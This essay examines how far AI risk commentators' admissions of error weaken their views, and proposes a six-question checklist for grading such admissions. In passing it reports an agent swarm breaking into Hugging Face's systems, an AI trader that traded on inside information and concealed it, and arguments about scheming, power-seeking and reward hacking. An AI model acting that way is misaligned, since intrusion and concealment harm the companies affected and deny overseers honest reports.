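Few commentators set out their old beliefs as clearly as the blogger and programmer Fernando Borretti. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) explained in September how he went from excitement about AI to extreme concern. He took one topic at a time, describing what he used to believe and why he stopped.

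On economics, he had reasoned that automation had always made people richer and that there would be new work for him. He now fears that AI could become better and cheaper than people at everything, and that a state with no need for its citizens' work might not bother to support them. He acknowledges that his old belief "may yet be true".

Borretti had hoped that alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem. Early chatbots could explain human morality, and their failures did little harm. Since about 2024, however, developers have relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward in training. He thinks this has made the models more capable but harder to understand and more likely to misbehave.

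He had assumed that people would want to stay in control. He gradually changed his mind as he saw how readily they let AI write their articles and code, and how many consulted it about major decisions. This is his weakest evidence, since someone who lets a chatbot draft a paper might still refuse to let it run a government.

He had been confident that people would stay in control because he believed both that they would want to and that engineers would solve alignment. He no longer believes either. He also said that he had not changed his mind about AI's appeal. Before chatbots, technological progress had seemed so slow to him that AI was the first thing to make the future exciting, and he still wonders what there would be to look forward to without it.

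Borretti gave no probabilities and little advice, and a month is too short to judge his later conduct. His account of what he used to think comes from memory, so a careful reader would compare it with his older posts.

#### A fivefold increase in one year

Liam Robins published his estimate of the chance of doom in 2025 and again in August 2026, which makes the comparison much easier. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) raised it from 3.38% to 17.42%. Most of the increase was caused by something other than the year's events, which a reader couldn't tell from the two totals alone.

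He starts with an "inside view", a figure that he calculates from the probabilities of several claims about AI. It rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. In 2025 he had then divided the inside view by more than ten, for three reasons: earlier prophecies of doom had failed, superforecasters were not very worried, and neither AI developers nor government officials seemed alarmed. Robins now rejects the first and third reasons. He gives the superforecasters' median estimate, 0.88% by 2050, a weight of 60%, and his own inside view the remaining 40%:

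0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Applying the new method to his old inside view would have given about 15.5%. New evidence about AI therefore accounts for only about 2 of the 14 points, and the other 12 come from what he calls a mistake in his method. He also admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary, and a weight of 80% would have produced about 9%. The year made him more hopeful in one respect, because a series of alarming but limited incidents had drawn people's attention to the danger before it was too late to respond.

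#### A stronger feeling and the same job

Another admission followed the July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an employee of an AI safety organisation who had never really believed in the more extreme dangers wrote, "I think I was wrong to dismiss the more extreme fears." The employee blamed a lack of technical understanding and a wish for an emotionally tolerable position.

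The employee's estimate of how long society has to react fell from five or ten years to possibly as little as six months. The employee kept the same job, which is reasonable, because someone who becomes more worried about AI has no reason to leave a safety organisation. The employee already wanted outside regulation of AI companies and now supports it more strongly.

The post gives an old probability of doom, 5–15%, but no new one. The employee now considers a serious loss of control the default outcome, but thinks society will more likely than not avoid it. The new probability could therefore be 15% or 45%, and only 45% would be a large change.

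### Two researchers who became less worried

Changes in the other direction can be just as large. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes two such changes from the winter of 2025–26. In one, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure applies even if researchers make no further progress on alignment. He thinks current models are better aligned than he expected and could help supervise more powerful ones.

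If his main conclusion was that extinction is about as likely as not, he has given it up, though even a 5% chance of extinction is good reason to work on preventing it.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025, telling Transformer there was "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. He had given his reasons a few weeks earlier in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* AI systems seemed to him kind and somewhat naive, and they were hard to make dishonest through instructions alone. In one experiment, an AI trader had illegally traded on inside information and hidden it, but it almost never did so when its instructions clearly discouraged this. He had also expected reinforcement learning to produce much more cheating than it had.

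Although he had resigned, he told researchers at Anthropic to keep going, and thought it would be terrible if everyone in the field quit at once. He had conceded one route to disaster but still believed in several others. The problems he thought now deserved more attention included animal suffering, terrorists' use of biological weapons and the possibility that someone might use AI to rule forever.

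Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, accepts much of the good news but says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because today's models aren't really superhuman. If he is right, Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso may have drawn too much comfort from how current systems behave. Both announced their changes of mind months before the attack on Hugging Face. Their old and new beliefs would lead them to react differently to such an attack, so their comments on it are worth looking up.

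### Alexander Turner and his theorems on power

Many arguments for catastrophe include the claim that a capable AI system would seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to give this claim a mathematical basis. Turner illustrates the idea on his website, TurnTrout, with an agent that can take a sweet now or wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. Each of the three outcomes gets a random value. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, waiting is best two thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes require it.

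Turner defines power as how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. If the value of each option is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average. An agent that waits can choose the better of two options, worth 2/3 on average, while one that takes the sweet has a single outcome, worth 1/2 on average. In this example, most goals favour the choice that gives the agent more power.

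#### What he withdrew

Turner now thinks he misapplied the mathematics. The theorems concern agents that make perfect choices for a given reward, and he had treated the reward as the agent's goal. But in training, reward is a signal that controls how strongly each experience changes the system, and a system trained with rewards need not have reward as its goal. The proofs are still valid, but he has withdrawn what Toulmin calls the warrant, the rule that connected them to the AI systems people build.

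In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote that this confusion had led him to misdirect "thousands of hours" and joked that he was an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. Another researcher had told him years earlier that perfect choices were the wrong thing to study. Turner argued back at the time, but later added a note to the exchange calling it a serious error to have ignored the criticism.

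His conduct fits the admission. He added a warning to the top of his old explanation and disclaimers to the paper. By September 2024, he had become less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment and thought most of the remaining risk came from people misusing AI. But he says on TurnTrout that he is still proud of the first paper and thinks its sequel, which doesn't assume perfect choices, might apply to realistic systems.

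#### Whose argument it weakens

Anyone who cited Turner's 2021 theorems as proof that trained AI systems will seek power has lost that support. People who made the argument informally have lost much less, because their case predates the theorems. Steve Omohundro published a version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the dangers of superintelligence in 2014. In a separate analysis, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim about power-seeking contains at least some truth but may be of limited use for predicting what AI will do.

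Turner's essay also attacks an argument that was Carlsmith's, not his own, so he had nothing to concede there. Carlsmith suggested that training might produce schemers, AI systems that behave well only to gain power later. He argued that there are more possible schemers than honest systems, because a schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, while an honest system needs fairly specific goals. Turner, quoting two other researchers, replied that there are also far more ways for a neural network to memorise its training examples than to learn a general rule, so the same reasoning would prove that networks only memorise, when in fact they do learn general rules.

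Readers should judge Turner's criticism of Carlsmith's argument on its merits, because his candour about his own theorems doesn't make the criticism right. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that his own version of the argument counts something else, but Turner didn't accept that reply.

The reassurance in Turner's essay also excluded systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own. When a commenter described long training of that kind, Turner agreed that it "could be a very bad idea". If Borretti is right that reinforcement learning has driven progress since 2024, the essay applies less to the most advanced systems now than it did when Turner wrote it.

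### What a lost bet concedes

A bet has exact terms, a deadline and a stake, so the loser can't easily deny having been wrong. But when he pays, he concedes only the claim he bet on. Whether the loss also weakens his other claims depends on why he made the bet.

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT his labour economics exam in the winter of 2022–23, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, who later challenged MIRI, that AI would not do well on his exams by 30 January 2029. According to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he wins if an AI scores at least an A- on five of Caplan's six most recent exams. When Caplan announced the terms, he justified his doubts by saying that at least 95% of new technologies that attract grand promises fail to fulfil them.

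Three months after the D, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A and the fourth-best mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reported the result "to my surprise and no small dismay". He first suspected that the model had seen his blog post about the exam during training. If so, it would do worse on new questions, so he tried it on an exam for a course he had never taught before. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote "This is the real deal" after the model got the highest mark in the class.

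He tested his own excuse and dropped it when it failed, which reflects better on him than paying the bet would. Two exams didn't strictly settle the bet, although traders on a prediction market later put his chance of winning at only 7%.

The result should also have reduced his confidence in his general reason. Suppose he was 95% sure that AI would fail to keep its promises, and gave it a 5% chance of going from a D to an A in three months if he was right and a 50% chance if he was wrong. His confidence should then have fallen to 0.0475 ÷ 0.0725, or about 66%. He could therefore accept the exam results and still think, with less certainty, that AI would disappoint as a business. Neither belief settles whether AI could cause a catastrophe. An AI that passes exams is slightly more likely to be dangerous, but the terms of the bet didn't cover danger.

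In 2008, Caplan bet the journalist Mark Steyn that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. British voters chose to leave in 2016, but Britain didn't leave until 31 January 2020, so Caplan won by a month. Econlib quotes Steyn explaining that he had expected popular hostility to the EU to find political expression, and that Caplan had been shrewder about the obstacles politicians would put in its way. Steyn lost the bet but kept his larger view, and the 2016 vote was fairly good evidence for it.

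Sometimes someone losing a bet says how much of his larger view he is giving up. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu also bet that AI would progress more slowly than some people expected. In a comment on the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the two, apparently Barnett, said they were likely to lose because his "AI timelines were simply too long" and because he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones in the bet. The first reason is an error in his forecast for AI. If only the second were true, he could have kept that forecast and chosen better milestones next time.

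### What the admission cost

Listeners naturally consider what a speaker lost by admitting an error, as Woodard and Shields recommend for judging whether a change of mind is genuine. Matthews once angered the effective altruists by writing about their interest in AI, and he now works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. His admission may be sincere, but it probably pleases his colleagues and many of his readers, so a listener can't infer his sincerity from what he lost by making it. It would help to know whether he changed his mind before he took the job, and his articles from the years in between might show this. The employee who wrote about the swarm was likewise telling an audience concerned about AI that it was right to be concerned.

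Garriga-Alonso gave up a job and disappointed some allies. He pointed out that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it seem bigger, and he acted against that incentive by leaving. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that AI systems are safe. Someone who stayed in the field could have made the same argument equally well.

Caplan's public reputation was at stake when he admitted his error. He had won 24 bets in a row, a record well enough known that The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) took its headline from it. He risked that record over a few exam papers, and readers could learn very little from his admission about the chance of catastrophe. Matthews risked much less, but he gave up the main reason for his old position.

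## Grading real admissions with a checklist, and how the grading fails

A reader who looked only at what Caplan and Matthews risked would rank their admissions differently from one who looked only at how much of his case each gave up. Asking the same six questions about every admission makes it harder for one striking feature to decide the result.

| Question | What to look for | If it is missing |
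|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a reader find the old claim, word for word and with its date? | The original text or recording | Nobody can yet say what she conceded |
| 2. Did she give it as a reason for her main conclusion? | "Because", "therefore", or an earlier statement of what would change her mind | The concession is probably peripheral |
| 3. How large is the swing? | Her own estimates with and without the point, or a range guessed from her record | With a small swing, the concession is light however frank it is |
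| 4. Does she name a fault in her reasoning? | A mistake she could make again on another subject | Blaming a date or an event suggests an excusing concession, and claiming a virtue suggests a flattering one |
| 5. Would she accept the admission without its qualifiers? | The same admission elsewhere without the "if" or "but" | It is conditional, unless the qualifier is true and older than the failure |
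| 6. What changed afterwards? | New probabilities, advice or plans that fit the swing | The point may have mattered less than she said |

This new checklist draws on Goldman, Toulmin, Tetlock, Woodard and others, but none of them proposed it. Nobody has validated it or run an experiment comparing readers who use it with readers who trust their first impression.

The result should be a label with reasons, such as "light and excusing, because she gave up the date but none of her grounds for expecting the disaster". A count of passes can score a minor admission above a major one. The commentator who apologised for misjudging a June release could pass four questions by quoting her forecast, explaining her mistake, adding no qualifiers and giving up such forecasts. Another commentator who vaguely said that "the deception thing" was wrong, blamed bad luck and carried on as before would pass only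 three, even if deception had been her sole reason for expecting a catastrophe.

Giving some questions more points wouldn't solve this, because a swing of zero makes the admission light whatever the other answers are. A total also doesn't show which answers were guesses. If the grader writes down his reasons, someone who disagrees can say which answer is wrong. He can also give each part of a long admission its own label, or write "unclear".

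### Sarah Constantin withdraws an argument

In April 2023 the blogger Sarah Constantin published "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer", which explained why she wasn't worried about advanced AI killing everyone. She later withdrew that argument in *Rethinking AI*. There she names the old post and its month, but summarises it from her new point of view, so a careful grader would also read the original.

She answers the second question unusually clearly. She writes that her argument "mostly" rested on doubting that current methods would give machines the "special sauce" of human intelligence, and adds, "I no longer believe that." She now expects the industry to eventually create minds as intelligent as people in every sense.

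Constantin gives no probabilities, so the size of the swing is a guess. Suppose she used to think there was a 10% chance that the industry would build such minds and now thinks there is an 80% chance. If catastrophe is 10% likely with them and 0.5% likely without them, her estimate should rise from about 1.5% to about 8%. But she says she doesn't know what to expect once human-level AI exists. If the chance of catastrophe with such minds is 1% instead of 10%, her estimate should rise by only about a third of a percentage point, and if it is 50%, by nearly 35 points.

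She does name a fault in her reasoning, which was to assume that many possible and valuable things never get done because people are often lazy and cliquish. For example, she thought nobody would spend serious money on training robots with AI, and then the robot company Figure AI raised $675 million. She had overlooked how a "giant pile of money" favours whichever group is effective enough to win it. The same mistake could have made her forecasts about other industries wrong.

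She qualifies one sentence in the post, saying she no longer stands by the old post "as it's written". The admission still counts without that sentence, because she plainly gives up the central argument elsewhere.

Constantin lists what she still believes under a separate heading, which helps a grader. She thinks AI can't master the physical world without experimenting in it, and she would bet that any drug that reaches clinical trials will have been tested in the laboratory before it was tested in animals. She also thinks current models lack the kind of goal-seeking that would make them protect themselves or gather resources. These beliefs are reasons to expect the danger to come later, but they don't rule it out. Robots could give AI the physical experience it lacks, and she now expects future systems to match people in every sense, which presumably includes having goals.

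Little else had changed by the time she published. She still wasn't worried "on an emotional level", and she mostly sympathised with AI developers rather than activists calling for regulation. That is understandable, since she had only just lost her argument and said she needed to do a lot of reading first. She planned to consider whether a nonhuman mind would likely have goals incompatible with human life, and whether market forces select for safe AI. Her answers would supply the figure missing from the calculation, so a grader should look for them in her later posts.

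The concession is load-bearing, because she gave up most of her argument and offered no replacement. How worried she should now be is unclear.

### Daniel Kokotajlo reviews his forecast for 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI agents become able to take control from humanity. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The first question is easy to answer because the story's date is public and she quotes from it.

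Collier found much of the essay "frighteningly accurate". The essay describes language models becoming chatbots, then writing notes to themselves before answering, and then working as agents. Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes.

| What he had expected | What he conceded | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AI propaganda would surge and help to split the internet along ideological lines | "I basically missed this", though its effect may be as big as he said | Conditional, probably peripheral |
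| Companies would build chip factories quickly | "I do feel like I overestimated that" | Peripheral, if it was an isolated mistake |
| Developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy | "That was totally wrong" | Peripheral |
| AI assistants would play video games with their users | He should have worked out the costs | Peripheral |
| Competition would give chatbots more interesting views about themselves | He "probably put too much weight on market forces here" | Peripheral |

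The most candid admission, about Diplomacy, matters least. Agents arrived when he expected, but developers had trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. Fears about what capable agents might do hardly depend on their training tasks.

The propaganda forecast takes more checking. Kokotajlo told Collier that partisan chatbots converting people to their politics had not been his "main threat model", but he said so after the forecast had failed, so a grader should check whether his older writing treated mass persuasion as a route to disaster. If it did, the failed forecast removes one of several separate routes in his argument. His admission is also ambiguous, because he says he is "probably just wrong" but thinks the propaganda could be having its full effect unnoticed.

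The word "here" limits his admission about market forces to chatbots' personalities. Without it, the admission would apply to competition in general and could affect any scenario in which rivalry makes companies reckless. Nothing else in the interview suggests he meant it that broadly.

Collier suggested, based on the chip factories, that people who expect fast AI progress generally underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo said he used to believe this but now thinks it is a myth. As evidence, he said he had forecast no economic growth from AI by 2026, and that far more people use chatbots than he predicted. Collier replied that she was asking about physical things, not how widely people use AI. He answered that factories are only one physical thing among many, and that he had also predicted no self-driving cars.

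Suppose, with invented numbers, that catastrophe is 40% likely if factories and robots can keep pace with AI software, and 25% likely if they can't. Admitting an isolated mistake about factories might lower his confidence that they can from 70% to 65%, which would reduce his estimate of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. Accepting Collier's lesson might lower that confidence to 30% and reduce the estimate by 6 points, so the claim he refused to concede could matter more than the five he conceded combined.

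His later conduct is hard to use as evidence so far. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) quotes him as saying "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published" and adding that they had since lengthened a bit. He wrote this before the interview, so his concession there can't have caused it. Readers can test it like any other change of date, by checking whether he had published the longer estimate when AI 2027 came out.

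All five concessions are therefore light, which is reasonable because the essay did so well. Readers may trust AI 2027 more because of that record, and Kokotajlo thinks they should, though he says the added trust should be "not infinite". By his own count, the old essay covered three big technological transitions, and he lists at least four more in AI 2027. If he had an 80% chance of timing each one correctly, he would get the first three right about half the time, but all seven only about 21% of the time.

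### Gary Marcus marks his own predictions

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and one of the best-known critics of the methods behind chatbots, mainly concludes that making these systems bigger will not by itself produce AGI. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he wrote that investors had spent roughly half a trillion dollars on an idea he had "long argued was unlikely to succeed". Like Chollet's, his conclusion is about methods rather than whether AI is safe.

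Marcus also publishes forecasts that readers can check. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* sorts them by how confident he was. After the year ended, he reported in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that, by his own count, sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions had come true.

With that score he admits one miss, and how much it matters depends on which prediction failed. One of the seventeen predictions was that no single system would solve more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, a set of challenges for AI. If a system had solved eight, his main conclusion would have lost some support, much more than if he had been wrong about prices.

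Getting sixteen of seventeen predictions right is about what he should have expected. If "high confidence" means 90%, and the predictions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do at least that well 48% of the time. We learn less from the score about whether his judgement is better than his opponents'. He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, while Elon Musk guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any one person by about the end of that year. But Kokotajlo, who is far more worried about AI than he is, also expected AGI to arrive after 2025.

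Some forecasts are hard to grade. Marcus counts it in his favour that AI agents "didn't turn out to be reliable". A grader can compare this with the opposite claim, that they did turn out to be reliable, and ask which describes the year better. If people could defend both claims by pointing to different tasks, the prediction was too vague to count as a success or a failure.

In May 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote on X that the substance of his 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" was "100% correct". Three days later, Marcus (2026) called the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001". His reason was that Claude Code is neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines a neural network with conventional, rule-based software, though he added in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the conventional part is "a mess".

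The fifth question also applies to claims of success. Marcus says his 2022 essay called for adding symbolic tools to language models, so his definition would predate the result. He counts 53 such tools in Claude Code and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. But nearly all ordinary software is symbolic in this sense, so he needs to say what kind of system would not count. In 2021, Kokotajlo was expecting something like a language model that searches the web and runs programs. If such a system counts, the success of Claude Code doesn't favour either of them over the other.

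On this evidence, Marcus has not admitted an error that affects his main claims, and his one miss is graded "unclear" until a grader identifies what it was. This doesn't count against him, because a commentator whose main claim hasn't failed has no major error to admit.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another sceptic, makes it easier for others to grade him. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel, and promised to review them. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is his seventh annual review. Because he judges the same list each year, he can't quietly replace a failed forecast with an easier one.

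### Testing whether two graders agree

Other readers might label these three cases differently. Two people can separately grade the same set of, say, 40 admissions, using the same dated texts, to find out how much the labels depend on the grader.

| | Second grader: load-bearing | Second grader: light |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: load-bearing | 10 | 5 |
| First grader: light | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 30 of the 40, or 75%. But two people who labelled admissions at random would sometimes agree too. Each grader called 15 of the 40 load-bearing, or 37.5%, and the other 62.5% light. If they had handed out those labels blindly, they would have agreed 0.375 × 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.625 of the time, or about 53%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

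kappa = (0.75 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers often call 0.47 moderate. With only 40 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75.

High raw agreement can tell us little when one label is rare. Suppose two graders each grade the same 40 admissions. Both call 34 of them light, and each calls three others load-bearing that the other calls light. They agree 85% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero because they never agree that an admission is load-bearing.

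The written reasons show where graders disagree. Graders who disagree about whether a commentator offered a claim as a reason can reread the text together. If they disagree about the swing, they probably disagree about AI itself, and rereading won't help. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, since two people with the same prejudice will often agree.

#### Partisan grading

Listeners tend to treat a concession as fatal when they dislike the commentator's conclusion, and as minor when it comes from an ally. A sceptic could easily decide that Kokotajlo's mistake about chip factories refutes AI 2027. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's fears could call the mistake minor, but treat Constantin's post as proof that sceptics have run out of arguments. Both could do this without misquoting anyone, because the swing is usually a guess and each can guess in the direction he prefers.

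The table above can hide partisan grading. Suppose one grader is worried about AI and the other is sceptical. Only the worried grader calls five of the admissions load-bearing, and all five came from sceptics. Only the sceptical grader calls another five load-bearing, and all of those came from worried commentators. Both graders would look equally strict overall. Yet if their disagreements had nothing to do with camp, and each was equally likely to favour either side, all ten would fit this pattern only about once in a thousand times. It is worth choosing graders from opposite camps and sorting their disagreements by the speaker's side.

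#### Removing the names

To keep graders from recognising and favouring an ally, someone who takes no part in the grading can replace the commentator's name, employer and book titles with "Commentator 7", and replace "catastrophe is likely" or "fears of catastrophe are misplaced" with "conclusion C". The graders then read that Commentator 7 gave two joint reasons for C in 2022 and has now withdrawn one of them.

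Removing the names and conclusion works best for the second and fifth questions, which are about the argument's structure. It works less well for the swing, because a grader can't estimate how much a reason supports C without knowing both the reason and C. As a compromise, one pair of graders can map the argument with the names and conclusion removed, and a second pair can estimate the swing from the full text.

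Famous cases are hard to disguise. Most people who follow AI would recognise Hinton in a forecast about radiologists, even with his name removed. Graders should write down who they think the speaker is, so that someone can check whether they were more lenient towards people they recognised. The person who removes the names may also be partisan, and could cut a sentence that made the concession look larger.

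### Whether novices can use such a list

The philosopher Johnny Brennan doubts that novices can use criteria like Anderson's as easily as she thinks. Boyd (2022) explains in *Trusting scientific experts in an online world* that Brennan argues outsiders generally don't know what insiders know, such as which experts their colleagues respect and which of their practices are dubious. He thinks the problem is worst for people who already hold the wrong opinion, because they need the criteria most but lack the knowledge to apply them and tend to resist correction. For example, someone certain that AI is harmless would probably misjudge how much each worried commentator's concession affects their main claims, yet believe he had been thorough.

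Brennan suggests that novices examine themselves as they examine experts. A reader could grade a concession from his own side first, or ask what label he would give it if the speaker were on the other side. Brennan is cautious about how much this would help, since people who are unaware of their bias may also be bad at looking for it.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. He accepts that the usual criteria pick out reliable experts, but thinks novices lack the expertise to use them properly. Brennan's example is William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change. Brennan thinks Happer is speaking outside his field, and asks how a novice could know that. Levy replies that climate science draws on physics, so a novice who learned that Happer is a physicist still couldn't tell whether he was speaking outside his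 field.

Track records are also hard to judge when experts dispute what happened. One estimate that Levy cites links the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, but other research finds that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. Experts still haven't settled the question, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure. Levy concludes that people mostly use criteria to extend trust they already have. For example, whether someone trusts a university's experts depends on whether they already trust the university.

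His example of a car mechanic fits the third question on the checklist. If new brake pads work, the customer knows that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the car needed them. Similarly, a novice can see that a forecast failed without being able to tell whether the commentator's argument depended on it.

There are two partial replies. First, the checklist is meant to do less than the criteria Levy attacks. A reader who asks what Constantin gave up doesn't have to decide whether AI is dangerous or whether she is a good judge of it. He still has to trust that her old post is authentic, but people with opposite views on AI can usually agree on that.

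Second, he can often use what the commentator said about the swing instead of estimating it himself. Constantin, for example, said what her argument mostly rested on. Kokotajlo and Collier disagreed about what the chip factories showed, and a novice who decided which of them was right would be doing what Levy warns against. In such a case the right label is "unclear", with a note of what each of them thinks.

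Levy would rather improve the signals people see than train them to read signals better. He compares the problem to one that arose as societies grew large and anonymous. Buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, so laws and trade associations developed to assure quality. An equivalent for commentators might be an independent archive that stores their dated forecasts and has people from both camps grade them.

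### Commentators who learn the signs

If audiences began to reward admissions that do well on the checklist, commentators would learn to write them. Boyd mentions the worry that people can display openness and sincerity without being reliable, and that experts tend to advertise their successes and hide their failures. He also describes a 2019 study of climate change denial on Facebook, in which deniers linked to networks of blogs that repeated and cited one another's claims. This made non-experts look like experts and filled search results with misleading pages.

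A commentator could imitate most of the signs with little effort. She could quote an old claim with its date, admit a fault in her reasoning and leave out every "if". She could even prepare years ahead by announcing that her whole case depends on a forecast she expects to be wrong, so that she looks brave when she later concedes it.

These signs become weaker evidence of candor as more commentators imitate them. Suppose half of commentators are candid and half are only managing their reputations, and 80% of the candid ones write admissions of this kind. If 10% of the others do too, a reader who sees such an admission should be 89% sure that its author is candid. If that 10% rises to 60% as the others learn the style, the reader should be only 57% sure.

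Imitation does less damage to the judgement of weight, because that judgement doesn't depend on the speaker's motive. If a commentator concedes a point and falsely claims it was essential, readers will expect her estimate of the chance of catastrophe to fall sharply. She could publish a lower figure and otherwise go on as before, but then her advice and actions would start to contradict it.

### Unequal exposure to refutation

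Sceptics have more opportunities to be proved wrong than worried commentators do. Each new model is a chance to test claims about what AI cannot do, but a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe this century can go untested for decades.

Suppose each camp makes 100 claims and 30% of each camp's claims are false. Within three years, events test 80 of the sceptics' claims and 10 of the worried camp's, exposing 24 errors by the sceptics and 3 by the worried camp. If both camps admit half of their exposed errors, the sceptics make about eight times as many admissions, although the camps are equally reliable and honest. The sceptics' admissions would also touch their main claims more often if "AI can't do this" was one of their main reasons for feeling safe.

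Collier told Kokotajlo that she found herself agreeing with a remark she had seen online, that the "crazy bullish futurists" have so far been right about AI more often than the "sensible moderates". He said the moderates "keep getting wrecked", though he also named people who had expected AGI too soon, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Collier and Kokotajlo were comparing the two sides' predictions about the speed of progress, which events have already tested. The comparison can't be extended to catastrophe, because neither side's predictions about that have had much of a test.

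Sceptics can more easily be right on some kinds of forecast. If AGI arrives in the tenth year, someone who predicted every January that it wouldn't arrive that year will have been right nine times out of ten, but will have given no warning of the year it did. Marcus, for example, calls his prediction of no AGI in 2026 or 2027 a "holdover from last year". Worried commentators who name an early date, by contrast, can be wrong in public several times before anyone knows whether the danger was real.

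A fairer comparison counts errors as a share of the claims that events have tested. In the example above, the sceptics got 24 out of 80 wrong and the worried camp got 3 out of 10 wrong, which is 30% for both. But with only ten tested claims, the worried camp's true error rate could easily be half that or nearly double.
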